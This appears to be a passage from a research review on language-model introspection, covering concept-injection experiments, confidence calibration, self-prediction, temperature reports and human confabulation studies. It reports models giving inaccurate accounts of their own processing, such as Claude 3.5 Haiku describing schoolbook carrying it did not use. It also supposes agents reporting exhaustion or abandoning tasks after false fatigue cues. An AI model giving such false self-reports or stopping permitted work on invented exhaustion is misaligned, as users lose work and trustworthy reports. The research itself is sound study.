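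To test these roles, the researchers replaced the output of selected heads with output from another run. After an injection, restoring the gate heads' normal output made the model answer "none" more often, even when the router heads still carried the location. In another test, the researchers gave the gate heads output from a run with an injection at one position, and the router heads output from a run with an injection at a different position. The models then named the router heads' position in 38 to 40 percent of trials and the gate heads' position in 3 to 5 percent.

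Macar and colleagues had earlier found a similar division in Gemma 3 27B, using a different method. Many small components respond to the injection and together suppress other components that normally make the model answer no. When the researchers reset the suppressed components to their normal values, the detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent.

Both studies support the idea that a model can contain information about a change without reporting it. They also explain how a model can answer "no" by default rather than after searching for evidence and finding none. But neither shows that the same components operate when a model describes its workload.

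### Preferences learned in training

As Lindsey acknowledges, models do not encounter injected thoughts in training or ordinary use. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) instead used preferences that a model had learned. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters. One was Gregor Samsa, whose choice of washing machine depended on the weights he gave to qualities such as noise and price. The training showed the model which machine he chose but never stated the weights.

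The researchers estimated the model's preference weights from its choices and separately asked the model to state them. Early in training, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its stated weights correlated at only 0.25 with the weights behind its choices. Later, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The model had learned to describe its preferences without being trained to describe them. The researchers had set the weights at random, so the model could not have guessed them from common sense.

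They then built 32 pairs of models from the early and late versions and taught both members of each pair the same new character. For each model, they estimated which newly trained parts mattered for choosing and which mattered for describing the choice. The overlap averaged 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, on a scale where 1 means identical patterns. This is evidence for grounding, because in the accurate models the same parts seem to support both the behaviour and the report.

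All the accurate models came from the late version and all the inaccurate ones from the early version, so the 32 pairs are more like one comparison repeated with 32 characters than 32 independent tests. Some other difference between the two versions could also have produced the overlap. A separate experiment helps address this, because a smaller model that normally reported its preferences poorly did markedly better when the researchers let only its early layers learn. They suggest that a preference must be stored early enough for the parts that produce descriptions to use it.

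Unlike a learned preference, effort and remaining room change during a task. Geiping studied something closer to these changing states by training models to report facts about their own processing of a particular word, such as which expert it went to or how uncertain the next-token prediction was. The models learned to do this without losing other abilities. He also requires that natural changes in the state alter the report even when the visible text stays the same. His models needed special training, so the results don't show whether models without that training can report such facts.

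### Is the model only detecting something odd?

Singh and colleagues object that Lindsey's experiment can't show whether the model detects that someone altered its activations or just that something is unusual, because both are true exactly when there is an injection. They therefore added a condition with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept.

Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B passed the original test but often reported an injected thought when the obsession came from the prompt. Counting this as a mistake is partly unfair, because the only other choice was to report nothing. But the models also failed when the researchers added a separate answer for manipulation through the text. Llama mostly chose injection regardless of the actual condition, and Qwen mostly chose no intervention.

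The distinction between an instruction and a change in the model's activations matters for illusory fatigue. A model that can't make this distinction may also be unable to tell the effects of a long task from a note saying it is worn out. In both cases, it might detect that something was different and report exhaustion.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* replies that detecting an internal change can be part of introspection if the report depends on the change and does not merely translate it into words. In the study, random patterns of the same size rarely produced correct positions and did not increase false alarms. The researchers take this as evidence against a general detector of anything unusual. But they had selected the concepts for being easy to detect and had not screened the random patterns. The comparison shows that the models respond to some patterns more than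 others, which would also happen with a general detector that misses some patterns.

The reply to Lederman and Mahowald is also incomplete. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave their model a numbered list of nine concepts and read its choice from a late layer. With one prompt, this method identified "programming" almost every time and "death" 89 percent of the time, but never "cats" or "bread". Since the injection had ended and the order of the list kept changing, the model was not just repeating a steered word. Lederman and Mahowald answer that the effects of an injection can persist without the model recognising them, and Pearson-Vogel's team accepts this limitation.

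More fundamentally, Singh and colleagues argue that no pattern of answers can prove that a model represents its own state. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew too large. Its reports would be correct, and for the right reason, but it would not represent the state as the model's own. They recommend looking inside the model for a separate self-monitoring process. The gate and router heads are a step in that direction, but they could also be a more elaborate version of the simple rule.

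The simple rule would still be useful for judging reports of effort. People can rely on a smoke alarm that responds to smoke and not to steam, even though it doesn't understand fire, and tracking requires no more than that. The confusion between prompts and injections is therefore a more serious problem for these reports than the lack of proof of self-representation.

### Applying the method to effort

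The injection experiments described here did not ask models how hard they were working or how tired they were. Lederman and Mahowald included "effort" and "stress" among their 821 words but asked only whether the model detected a thought and what the thought was about. A model that noticed the concept of effort would be like a person thinking about hard work without having done any.

Some models in Lindsey's study detected injected thoughts, so some reports of effort could also depend on a model's internal state. But even these models missed most injections, despite a full explanation of what to look for, so the result does not make an unprompted "I'm running out of energy" credible.

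Researchers could adapt the method by injecting the "weary" pattern that Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They could do this halfway through a task, with plenty of tokens remaining and the text unchanged, and ask the model how much capacity it had left. They could also inject an unrelated pattern of the same strength to test whether any disturbance has the same effect. As with Mistral's motivation ratings, they could ask the model about another assistant too, to test whether it was describing itself.

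If the model reported exhaustion and did worse only after the "weary" injection, the result would look like illusory fatigue with the false belief planted directly. It would not show that the belief caused the worse work, because the injection could affect the report and the work separately. It would also not show that the model can detect a real loss of ability. To test that, researchers would have to reduce the ability itself, as the lower-precision comparison for the Fatigue Index might, and ask the model before it could read any bad work of its own.

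## Reports of confidence and of the model's own settings

A model's stated confidence in an answer is a claim about its own ability. Researchers can test that claim just by checking whether the answers are correct, without planting anything inside the model.

### Three numbers for one answer

A model's stated confidence, the probability it assigns to its answer, and its accuracy need not match. For example, a model might answer a multiple-choice question with "B" and say it is 90 percent sure, even though it gave the token "B" a probability of 70 percent and gets only 60 percent of such questions right.

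The self-report here is the model's stated confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the researchers showed a model the question, the four options and its own earlier answer, then had it choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without any reasoning.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80 percent of the answers it is 80 percent sure of. Imagine that a model gives 100 answers. It says it is 90 percent sure of 50 of them and gets 35 right, which is 70 percent. It says it is 60 percent sure of the other 50 and gets 30 right, which is exactly 60 percent. The usual summary averages the two gaps, weighted by the number of answers:

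Expected calibration error = 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 percentage points

A model that reported 65 percent confidence in every answer would have no calibration error on these questions, because it got 65 of the 100 right. But its confidence would not help anyone decide which answers to trust. Researchers also measure discrimination, which is how often a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one. The score is about 0.5 if confidence is assigned at random, and 1 if every right answer gets a higher confidence than every wrong one.

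### Early results on what models know

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. When the largest model chose between lettered options, the probabilities it gave them closely matched how often they were correct. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse. A version trained on human feedback, as chat assistants are, looked badly calibrated until the researchers spread its probabilities more evenly across the options.

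The researchers also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. A model produced 30 answers to each question, and the share that were correct served as the training target. After training only on trivia, the largest model's discrimination was 0.86 on new trivia questions but 0.61 on a story-completion task. Its predictions rose when the researchers supplied a document containing the answer, and changed sensibly with good and bad hints on mathematics problems. The predictions therefore depended partly on what the model could do with the material it was given.

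This work helped start the field, but most of its measurements came from probabilities or from an output that the researchers added. People who use an assistant usually see only its replies.

### Stated confidence since 2025

Training a model to follow instructions may weaken the connection between the confidence it expresses in words and the confidence implied by its probabilities. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two in base models, which have only learned to predict text, and in models further trained to follow instructions. As model size increased, agreement between the two tended to rise among base models but levelled off or fell among instruction-tuned models.

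A model's stated confidence can match the probability it assigns to its answer even when neither is a good guide to whether the answer is right. On a task about humorous edits of names, the models' stated confidence closely followed their probabilities, but that confidence was misplaced because their accuracy was fairly low.

In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) used several methods to ask three models from 2024 how confident they were. The table shows GPT-4o's results on 100 ordinary factual questions and 100 much harder ones.

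| How the researchers asked | Accuracy, ordinary | Confidence, ordinary | Accuracy, hard | Confidence, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With each answer | 74% | 77% | 31% | 87% |
| After answering ten questions | 74% | 78% | 36% | 78% |
| About ten questions, without answering them | 74% | 75% | 36% | 25% |

When GPT-4o stated its confidence along with each answer, it was more confident on the hard questions, although it got less than half as many right. Its confidence fell to a sensible level only when it estimated how many questions it could answer before, and without, attempting them. The last two rows both use groups of ten, so the grouping can't explain the difference between 78 and 25 percent. Producing the answers seems to have raised the estimate. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model is mainly occupied with answering, so it falls back on a typical confidence figure. Another possible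 explanation is that the model treats the fluency of its answer as a sign that the answer is good.

Separating the two questions makes calibration worse on easy material. Llama 3 70B got 90 percent of college biology questions right either way, but its calibration error rose from 1.4 to 17.1 points because its confidence estimates became too low. The paper overstates the benefit for GPT-4o, apparently because it swaps that model's averages with Claude 3 Sonnet's. It reports a 58 percent drop in average calibration error compared with asking for confidence alongside each answer, but the figures for individual subjects give a drop of about 43 percent, from 23.2 to 13.2 points.

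Asking a model before it does the work does not guarantee a good forecast either. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of graduate economics problems from 1 to 10 without solving them. The ratings correlated only weakly with accuracy (−0.185). The models could identify the very hardest problems, but below that level their ratings did little to predict which ones they would get right. Bhattacharyya and colleagues collected effort ratings after models had answered, and those were more informative. Attempting a problem may give a model useful evidence about its difficulty even while inflating the model's confidence.

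### Playing the expert

Xu and colleagues also told the models to answer as an expert in the subject, a layman or a randomly chosen person. All three models stated higher confidence as the expert and lower confidence as the layman, but their accuracy stayed about the same. Llama 3 and Claude 3 also stated lower confidence as a woman than as a man, again with little change in accuracy. GPT-4o's confidence estimates barely differed between the two.

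Low confidence is reasonable for a real layman, who would fail many physics questions. The mismatch arises because the model estimated the layman's score but answered the questions with its own knowledge.

Unlike in illusory fatigue, the message here changed the report but not the performance. If an assistant sounds more confident after being told "You are a leading physicist", the increase reflects the prompt and isn't evidence that its physics is right. The same caution applies to an agent that sounds drained after a user remarks on how long the session has been.

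### Does a model know itself better than another model does?

Another model could have produced most of these confidence estimates by reading the same questions and answers. Philosophers use the term privileged access for knowledge of one's own mind that other people can't get in the same way. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can feel but a friend has to infer from the time since lunch or your bad temper.

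*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested for privileged access by having two models predict the behaviour of one of them. The researchers trained Llama 70B on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's. They then asked Llama, for example, what the second character of its answer to a given prompt would be, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. Llama had to predict its answer without writing it out first.

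On new sets of prompts, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 percent of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8 percent of the time. When the task was to predict GPT-4o, GPT-4o scored 49.4 percent and Llama scored 36.6 percent. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the advantage can't come from one of them being better at prediction. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour did not close the gap, because its score stopped improving at about 35 percent.

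The model's predictions about itself also changed when its behaviour changed. The researchers trained GPT-4o to imitate another model's answers to 1,000 prompts, none of which asked GPT-4o about itself, and then asked it to predict its own answers to other prompts. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 percent of the time.

Binder and colleagues suspect that a model predicts its own behavior by starting to compute the answer internally and then reading off the property it was asked about. That would explain why it succeeds only for short answers. Even after training, models did no better than always guessing the most common response when predicting the mood of a film review they would write, the main character's name in a story, or the length of their response. The failure to predict length matters most for reports of effort. Models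 also had no special insight into whether a user's hint or challenge would change their answers. GPT-4o predicted this about Llama slightly better than Llama did, at 76.5 percent against 74.5.

### A stricter comparison with near twins

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that Binder's team compared models that differ in many ways. Llama may predict Llama's behavior better than GPT-4o does simply because GPT-4o is less similar to Llama. A fairer comparison would use a very similar model, such as a copy of the same model trained from a different random start.

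They tested 21 open models, including several such copies, on pairs of sentences in which one was grammatical and the other was not. They first measured which sentence a model was more likely to write:

Direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

They then asked the model directly, with questions such as which sentence was better English, and measured how strongly it favoured each answer. If a model had access to its own preferences, its answers should match them more closely than they match those of a nearly identical model.

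The replies showed no such advantage once the researchers accounted for how similar the models were. Even within a single model, the correlation between the replies and the direct preferences never exceeded 0.25 on the 294 pairs that divided the models. A model's own probabilities also had no advantage in a second experiment, in which models chose the better next word. The models judged grammar well by both methods, but they seem to have used something different to answer questions about sentences than to write them.

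The twin test is very demanding because when two models have almost the same preferences, even a perfect description of one will fit the other nearly as well. The weak correlation within each model is therefore the more damaging result. Kadavath and colleagues had tested an intermediate case, using two models of about equal ability trained on different text. Each model was somewhat better at predicting what it knew than what the other knew.

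The two studies can both be right, because Binder's models had special training and only had to predict short answers, while Song's had no such training and had to report a preference between sentences. Song's grammar result is more relevant to an ordinary assistant, which has had no training in self-prediction. However, Lederman and Mahowald treat Lindsey's concept injection experiments as a demonstration of privileged access. An outside model reading the unchanged text would have had no evidence of the injected concept.

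### Guessing the temperature

A language model produces a probability for each possible next token, and software then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is:

New probability ∝ (original probability)^(1/temperature)

If a model gives "sunny" a probability of 80 percent and "wet" 20 percent at a temperature of 1, a temperature of 0.5 raises "sunny" to 94 percent, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 67 percent. High temperatures therefore produce stranger text because the model picks unlikely words more often.

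The software applies the temperature after the model has computed its probabilities. Unless someone tells the model the setting, the model can infer it only from the words it has already written.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini models to report on themselves. One model wrote a poem and then claimed to have read it aloud several times, which was plainly a confabulation. Comșa and Shanahan judged a report about temperature more favourably. They asked the model to write a short sentence about elephants and then say whether its temperature setting was high or low. At 0.5, the model wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, called this simple and factual, and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents", remarked on the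 odd imagery, and answered "HIGH".

Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal form of introspection because they define a report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause it. Here the temperature affected the sentence, and the sentence led to the verdict. They chose the examples to illustrate a concept and say that the model's verdicts were not always accurate. The model's report would fail Lindsey's criterion of internality, because its evidence is text the model has already written.

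Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply with an analogy. Suppose someone takes your temperature while you sleep and shows you the thermometer when you wake. You can correctly say that you have a fever, and the fever caused the reading, but you have not introspected, because anyone could have read the thermometer. They propose that introspection must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

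They also showed that a model's report of its own temperature setting can easily be wrong. They asked four GPT and Gemini models for a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" sentence or just a sentence, at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. Three of the four also answered "HIGH" more often after writing about unicorns or murlocs (video game creatures) than after writing about elephants.

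In a second test, models judged sentences that they or other models had written at low and high temperatures. They were no better at judging their own, but no model's accuracy was above chance, so the sentences may not have contained enough evidence to reveal an advantage. Comșa and Shanahan had chosen an older Gemini model because its writing varied more with temperature.

Temperature is hard for a model to report because models are built without an internal record of it. Failure to report it is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can report something its activations do contain, such as how uncertain it is about the next word.

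### A cause in plain sight

The temperature error resembles the misattribution in Clarkson's explanation of illusory fatigue. Here the actual state was the temperature setting, which the model judged from the strangeness of its own sentence. It attributed that strangeness to the temperature, although the user's instruction had caused it.

According to Clarkson, tired people allowed for an outside cause when they heard of one. The word "crazy" in the request gave the models an equally good outside explanation, but their reports mostly did not allow for it.

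The comparison doesn't extend to performance, because the models had no further task to do after their verdict. A fuller test would hold the temperature fixed, lead a model to believe the temperature was very high, and then give the model arithmetic problems. If the model abandoned problems it could normally solve, or started making mistakes, the case would be much closer to illusory fatigue.

### Training a model to report its own numbers

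In October 2026, Geiping tried to give models accurate access to internal quantities by training them on the correct answers. He calls this ability proprioception, after people's sense of where their limbs are, and distinguishes it from introspection because anyone with access to the computation can check the reports.

The questions covered which expert a word went to, the probability of the next token, and the entropy, or uncertainty, of the prediction. The main model, LFM2.5-8B, has 32 experts in each relevant layer.

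Training changes a model, so an answer that was correct at the start may become false as training continues. Geiping therefore took each correct answer from the same computation he was using to train the model to report it. The model filled in fixed sentences in the first stage and answered in ordinary conversation in the second. He also gave less weight to answers that a simple lookup table could supply, such as which expert usually handles the word "cat" at a given layer.

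The table shows accuracy after the second stage, for models trained on one family of questions at a time.

| What the model had to report | Chance | Lookup table | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top expert for a word at a given layer | 3.1% | 19.0% | 62.8% |
| Entropy of the next-token prediction | 5.6% | 21.8% | 53.8% |
| Probability given to the token that came next | 1.0% | 26.3% | 36.1% |
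| Top expert's share of the routing weight | 1.0% | 5.6% | 8.4% |
| The same token's probability at an earlier layer | 1.0% | 76.5% | 78.1% |
| Layer at which the prediction settles | 4.2% | 40.2% | 42.1% |

The comparison with the lookup table matters more than the comparison with chance, because the table has no access to the model's state. The trained model scored 78 percent where guessing gets 1 percent, but the table did almost as well. The results for experts and entropy are much stronger. On words where the table was wrong about the expert, the trained model was still right 45 percent of the time.

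The skill carried over to questions about words from further back in a conversation and to questions about the model's own earlier reports. Other models, including Qwen models with 256 experts per layer, also learned to name experts, with varying success.

Geiping also tested whether the reports track the model's state. When two experts are nearly tied for a word, small rounding differences sometimes change which one gets it, depending on whether the text runs alone or alongside other requests, so the state can change while the text stays the same. In these cases, the model usually named one of the two candidates but could only guess which one it had used. A model could produce this pattern by inferring from the text which expert a word should go to, without detecting which one it went to. But when Geiping forced words to different experts, the reports stayed well above chance in most conditions,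 so they depended somewhat on the actual route.

### Side effects of the training

Learning to report entropy and token probabilities did little to improve the model's reports of confidence in its answers. On trivia questions, its calibration error fell from 19.9 to 18.1 points, and its discrimination fell slightly, from 0.78 to 0.75. This is not very surprising, because a model can be almost certain that the next word is "Sydney" and still be wrong about the capital of Australia.

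Before this training, the model never said that someone had injected a concept into it. Afterwards, it reported 20.6 percent of real injections but also claimed an injection in 34.9 percent of trials that had none. Practice in answering questions about its internal state had apparently biased it toward reporting something.

Geiping found few changes in honesty or safety, and the trained models less often claimed to have human attributes. He concludes that training can preserve general ability, though the model trained on all twelve kinds of question lost seven or eight points on a set of mathematics problems. He attributes such losses to imperfect training settings.

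### Could training do the same for effort?

The number of tokens used so far would be the easiest quantity to train a model to report, because software can count it exactly at any point. The report would not involve privileged access, since anyone can count the tokens in the text, but this would hardly matter to users. The number remaining is harder to report because it also depends on a limit that the developer sets outside the model. As with temperature, training cannot teach a model to report a setting that leaves no trace in anything it can read.

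When a model is asked how much work remains on a task, there is no exact answer yet. Researchers could have the model finish the same task many times and train it to state the average amount of work. Kadavath and colleagues used a similar approach with 30 answers per question. Merzouk's probes suggest that activations contain some of the necessary information, but Binder's models failed to predict the length of their own responses, so models may have difficulty accessing it.

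"Effort" has no agreed measurement. One candidate is the number of layers a model needs before its prediction settles, on the theory that harder words need more layers. In the last row of Geiping's table, which covers this measure, the trained model beat a lookup table by only two points. Nobody has shown that late-settling predictions correspond to anything a user would call hard work.

Training models only on tasks does not reliably make their self-reports accurate. When Atkinson and colleagues tried their fictional-character training on Qwen models of several sizes, only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to describe its new preferences well. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters tended to report preference weights opposite to the ones that guided their choices.

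Remaining ability looks more promising, because researchers can measure it. They could place the same problem after 10,000 and after 150,000 tokens of other text, measure how often a model solves it in each position, and train the model to predict that rate. To check that the model had not just learned to predict lower success after longer text, they would need some long texts that hurt performance and others of equal length that did not. They could then add a false message that the model was nearly worn out, or completely fresh, and see whether its prediction followed the message or its real chance of success.

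## People explaining a choice and a model explaining a sum

Without such training, a model asked about its own processing may give an explanation that merely sounds plausible. People do this too. In a 1977 study, shoppers explained why they preferred one of several identical pairs of stockings. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that a language model gave a false account of how it had added two numbers.

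### Four identical pairs of stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study presented as a consumer survey. An interviewer showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked which was the best quality. People favoured the pairs on the right. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* (Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani) gives the percentages from left to right as 12, 17, 31 and 40. That is about 6, 9, 16 and 21 people, where an even split would have been 13 each. Chance alone would produce a pattern this uneven only once or twice in a hundred such surveys.

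When the interviewer asked for reasons, people talked about the quality of the stockings, and nobody mentioned position. When asked directly whether position had affected their choice, nearly all said no, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer.

Nisbett and Wilson found the position effect by accident, after failing to influence people with the smell of the garments. Later studies have had mixed results. Nakajima and colleagues report that one team found the same bias with athletic socks, but only when people were in a hurry, and that a study of American supermarkets found that shoppers preferred the middle rows. In an earlier experiment, Nakajima's team put a blood-pressure cuff on one arm of each student, which led the student to pick items off a shelf with a particular hand.

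| Percentage choosing each position | Far left | Middle left | Middle right | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockings | 12 | 17 | 31 | 40 |
| Students using the right hand | 8 | 8 | 22 | 62 |
| Students using the left hand | 63 | 17 | 13 | 7 |

If something similar happened with the stockings, people may have preferred whichever pair was easiest to reach. Quality would still not be the reason, but the original study established little about what the reason was.

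### What the shoppers may have got right

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that the shoppers' answers may have been true. Suppose a shopper looks at the stockings from left to right and prefers each new pair unless it is worse than the last. If the pairs are identical, she ends up with the one on the far right. She has judged quality at every step, and position mattered only because it set the order in which she looked. They compare her to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes Thursday's, when nobody would say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced the choice.

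This is a good objection, but it doesn't fully defend the shoppers' explanations. If they had all followed the rule strictly, they would all have chosen the pair on the far right, but only 40 percent did. The rule also supports only the claim that the chosen pair was no worse than the others, but the shoppers had said it was the best.

A philosopher replying to Newell and Shanks suggests that the survey practically encouraged people to confabulate. There was no good reason to prefer any pair, so any reason they gave was bound to be wrong. The survey therefore tested introspection in a case where it could not succeed. A fairer test would use a choice that someone made for a reason the researchers knew, but the philosopher doubts that anyone could set this up.

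*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects on different grounds, arguing that sceptics confuse a mental process with its causes. A shopper might know that she compared fabrics and be unaware only of what decided her choice.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged from the start that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that the factors people named may sometimes have mattered more than the one being studied.

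### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

A sum is closer to the fair test, because a model that gets it right has used some method, and researchers can look for that method inside the model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for such methods in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model out of "features", each of which responds to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. They then traced which features influenced which others on the way to the answer.

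To add 36 and 59, the model used two routes at once. The rough route combined a number near 36 with a number near 60 and got a total near 92. The exact route used only the last digits, 6 and 9, and a memorised addition fact gave a total ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two routes together gave the right answer.

A user then asked the model how it had got 95. It described the method people learn at school, saying it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. The researchers traced how the model had reached 95 in this conversation too, and found the same two routes. The explanation was right that 6 and 9 determined the final digit, but the researchers found no sign that the model had carried anything or added the tens separately.

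Their method shows only part of what happens in a model. It gave them a satisfying picture for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. But they also tested the last-digit route by changing it. The feature for "6 plus 9" also helps the model work out the year of a journal article from its volume number. In one citation, the sum was 36 + 59, which is 95, so the year was 1995. When they replaced that feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model's answer changed to 1998, which ends in 8, as 9 plus 9 does.

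Other models don't seem to use the schoolbook method either. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized models and concluded that the models represent numbers along a helix and add them in a way that resembles turning a clock hand. On a dial numbered from 0 to 9, for example, a hand that starts at 6 and moves forward nine steps ends at 5, the last digit of 15.

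Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model learning to do sums and to explain them in different ways. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, nearly all written by people, whereas it learned to do them through repeated adjustments that improved its answers. Training did not require the model's explanations to match the method it used.

The question may also have been too vague. A teacher who asks "How did you get that?" often wants to hear a correct method, and the model's reply would have satisfied her. The researchers could have described both methods and asked the model which one it had used, to see whether it could report its own method more accurately.

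### Knowing oneself as one knows a stranger

Nisbett and Wilson thought people explain themselves in much the same way. When someone says he enjoyed a party because he liked the guests, he may have asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, then checked that none of his enemies had been there, without examining his own enjoyment. Haiku's answer likewise describes how people in general add.

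If people work this way, an outsider should be able to explain their behaviour about as well as they can. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a job applicant's file and judge how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was. Five details varied between files, including whether the applicant had spilled coffee during her interview. The readers then said how each detail had affected their judgments, while other people, who had never seen the file, guessed what the effects would be.

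The readers' reports and the outsiders' guesses were very similar, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99. Both groups were right about the real effects on judgments of intelligence. On the other three judgments, the readers' reports barely matched the real effects (correlations of −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11), and the outsiders' guesses were no more accurate. But each of these correlations compares only five averages, and averaging hides any individual reader who knew how her own judgments differed from other people's.

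The philosopher Peter Carruthers generalises the idea. In Geiping's summary of his view, people introspect by interpreting themselves, working out what they think and feel much as they would for a stranger, though with more evidence. Other philosophers, such as David Armstrong and William Lycan, have argued for an "inner sense" that detects mental states directly. An old objection is that nobody has found an organ for this sense.

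Recent evidence suggests that people understand their own choices better than Nisbett and Wilson thought. Newell and Shanks cite several later studies in which people explained their own behaviour better than observers could. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran five studies in which people chose between options that differed in several ways, such as homes to rent, and then described how they had decided. The researchers inferred each person's actual method from the choices and found that people described their methods more accurately than well-informed observers did. Unlike Nisbett and Wilson's identical stockings, these options differed in ways that could give people reasons for their choices. Sher and Winkielman (2014), however, expect gaps between thinking and self-report, and believe that Newell and Shanks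 understate the evidence for unconscious influences.

The two views are easier to reconcile for reports of fatigue than for explanations of choosing stockings. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know their own sensations, emotions and plans better than others do, but doubted that people can observe the processes behind them. "I feel drained" describes a sensation, and the speaker is probably the best judge of it. "That task drained me" names a cause, and "I can't do any more" is a prediction. Clarkson's explanation of illusory fatigue assumes that his participants noticed a feeling and then misjudged what it meant.

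False information about people's own bodies can change their behaviour without changing what they report. In a 1967 experiment by Valins and Ray, which Nisbett and Wilson describe, people with a fear of snakes heard what they believed was their own heartbeat. The recorded beat sped up before electric shocks but not when they saw pictures of snakes. Afterwards, they went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sounds were not their heartbeat, but they reported no less fear of snakes. Similarly, a model could slow down after a message about exhaustion but report that it feels fine.

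### Tiredness in people and the state of a model

People can judge their condition partly from their bodies. Geiping describes muscle spindles, receptors that register how long a muscle is and how fast it is stretching. Vibrating a tendon can distort their signals, but people can catch the error by looking at the limb. Nobody has found an equally clear receptor for mental tiredness, though heavy eyelids and wandering attention are signs of it. A language model has no such sensors. As Geiping points out, standard training also gives it no feedback on its internal states, and a token countdown reaches it only as text.

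Human tiredness also builds up over several demanding tasks, as in the studies of severe depletion that Baumeister and Vohs reviewed. A night's sleep usually relieves it. A model has no obvious reserve that runs down. Every token normally passes through the same layers, so the model does about as much computation for the hundred-thousandth token as for the tenth. Ordinary use does not wear down the numbers it learned in training.

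The amount of computation per token isn't perfectly constant. It rises somewhat as a conversation grows, because attention, the step that brings in information from earlier tokens, has more text to cover. The number of tokens a model writes makes a much larger difference to the total, particularly when the model reasons before answering. Bai and colleagues found that this number varies a good deal even between runs on the same problem. One answer can therefore take far more computation than another, mainly because the model writes more tokens.

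The software usually stores some of the results computed for each token, and later tokens can use them through attention. In Lindsey's experiment with the filled-in word "bread", models apparently used earlier activations to decide whether they had meant to say it. The stored results accumulate but don't tire, and a model's work can get worse as its context fills.

A new conversation removes all the accumulated context. But a new agent may still receive handover notes, as in Anthropic's restarts, and some assistants save memories between conversations. If such notes describe a long and exhausting project, the new agent may act tired, although it has done none of the work.

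People learn the word "tired" from other people too, but usually when they can connect it to a feeling, as when a parent says it to a child who is rubbing her eyes. A model has learned the word only from text, which gives it no state of its own to attach the word to, so Lindsey's warning about imitated introspection applies.

A lifetime of feedback helps people less than one might expect. A runner who feels finished and then manages another mile learns that she misjudged her strength, but explanations are harder to correct. Nisbett and Wilson give the example of a man who blames his insomnia on stress. If he sleeps well during a very stressful week, he can keep his theory by deciding that the stress exhausted him. Models get plenty of feedback in training on whether their answers are right, but rarely on whether they were right to say they could not continue.

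### What this means for the comparison with Clarkson

The biggest weakness in the comparison is that models have no known feeling of tiredness. Clarkson's rested participants interpreted a vague feeling, while his depleted participants looked for the cause of a strong one. For the comparison to hold, a model would need an internal signal that changed with its workload and affected its judgment of how much it could still do. Some activations carry information about the length of an answer, but no one has shown that models use it in this way. A model without such a signal could still do worse after a message saying it was exhausted. But it would have no feeling of tiredness to attribute to the message, so there is no reason to expect the reversal that Clarkson found after hard tasks.

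The first task also affects a model differently. In Clarkson's experiments, a hard task was supposed to change the person, and that change would last even after the worksheet was gone. For a model, hard and easy tasks leave different text and stored activations in the context, and deleting these returns the model to its starting state. The closest equivalent to actual depletion is therefore a context shown to make the model's answers worse, rather than a task that people would find tiring.

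The origin of a model's vocabulary matters much less for illusory fatigue than for whether anyone should take the model's report as a description of its state. Illusory fatigue concerns whether a false belief about being tired affects performance, and a model could act on such a belief even if it had learned everything it knew about tiredness from novels.

### Copies, repeated runs and readable activations

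Some of the same differences make the question easier to study. Clarkson had to compare different people, since nobody can unhear that a task is exhausting. With a model, researchers can copy the conversation just before the message about the task and continue each copy with a different message or none. They can also remove the hard task from some copies and leave it in others. Any consistent difference between the copies must then come from what the researchers changed.

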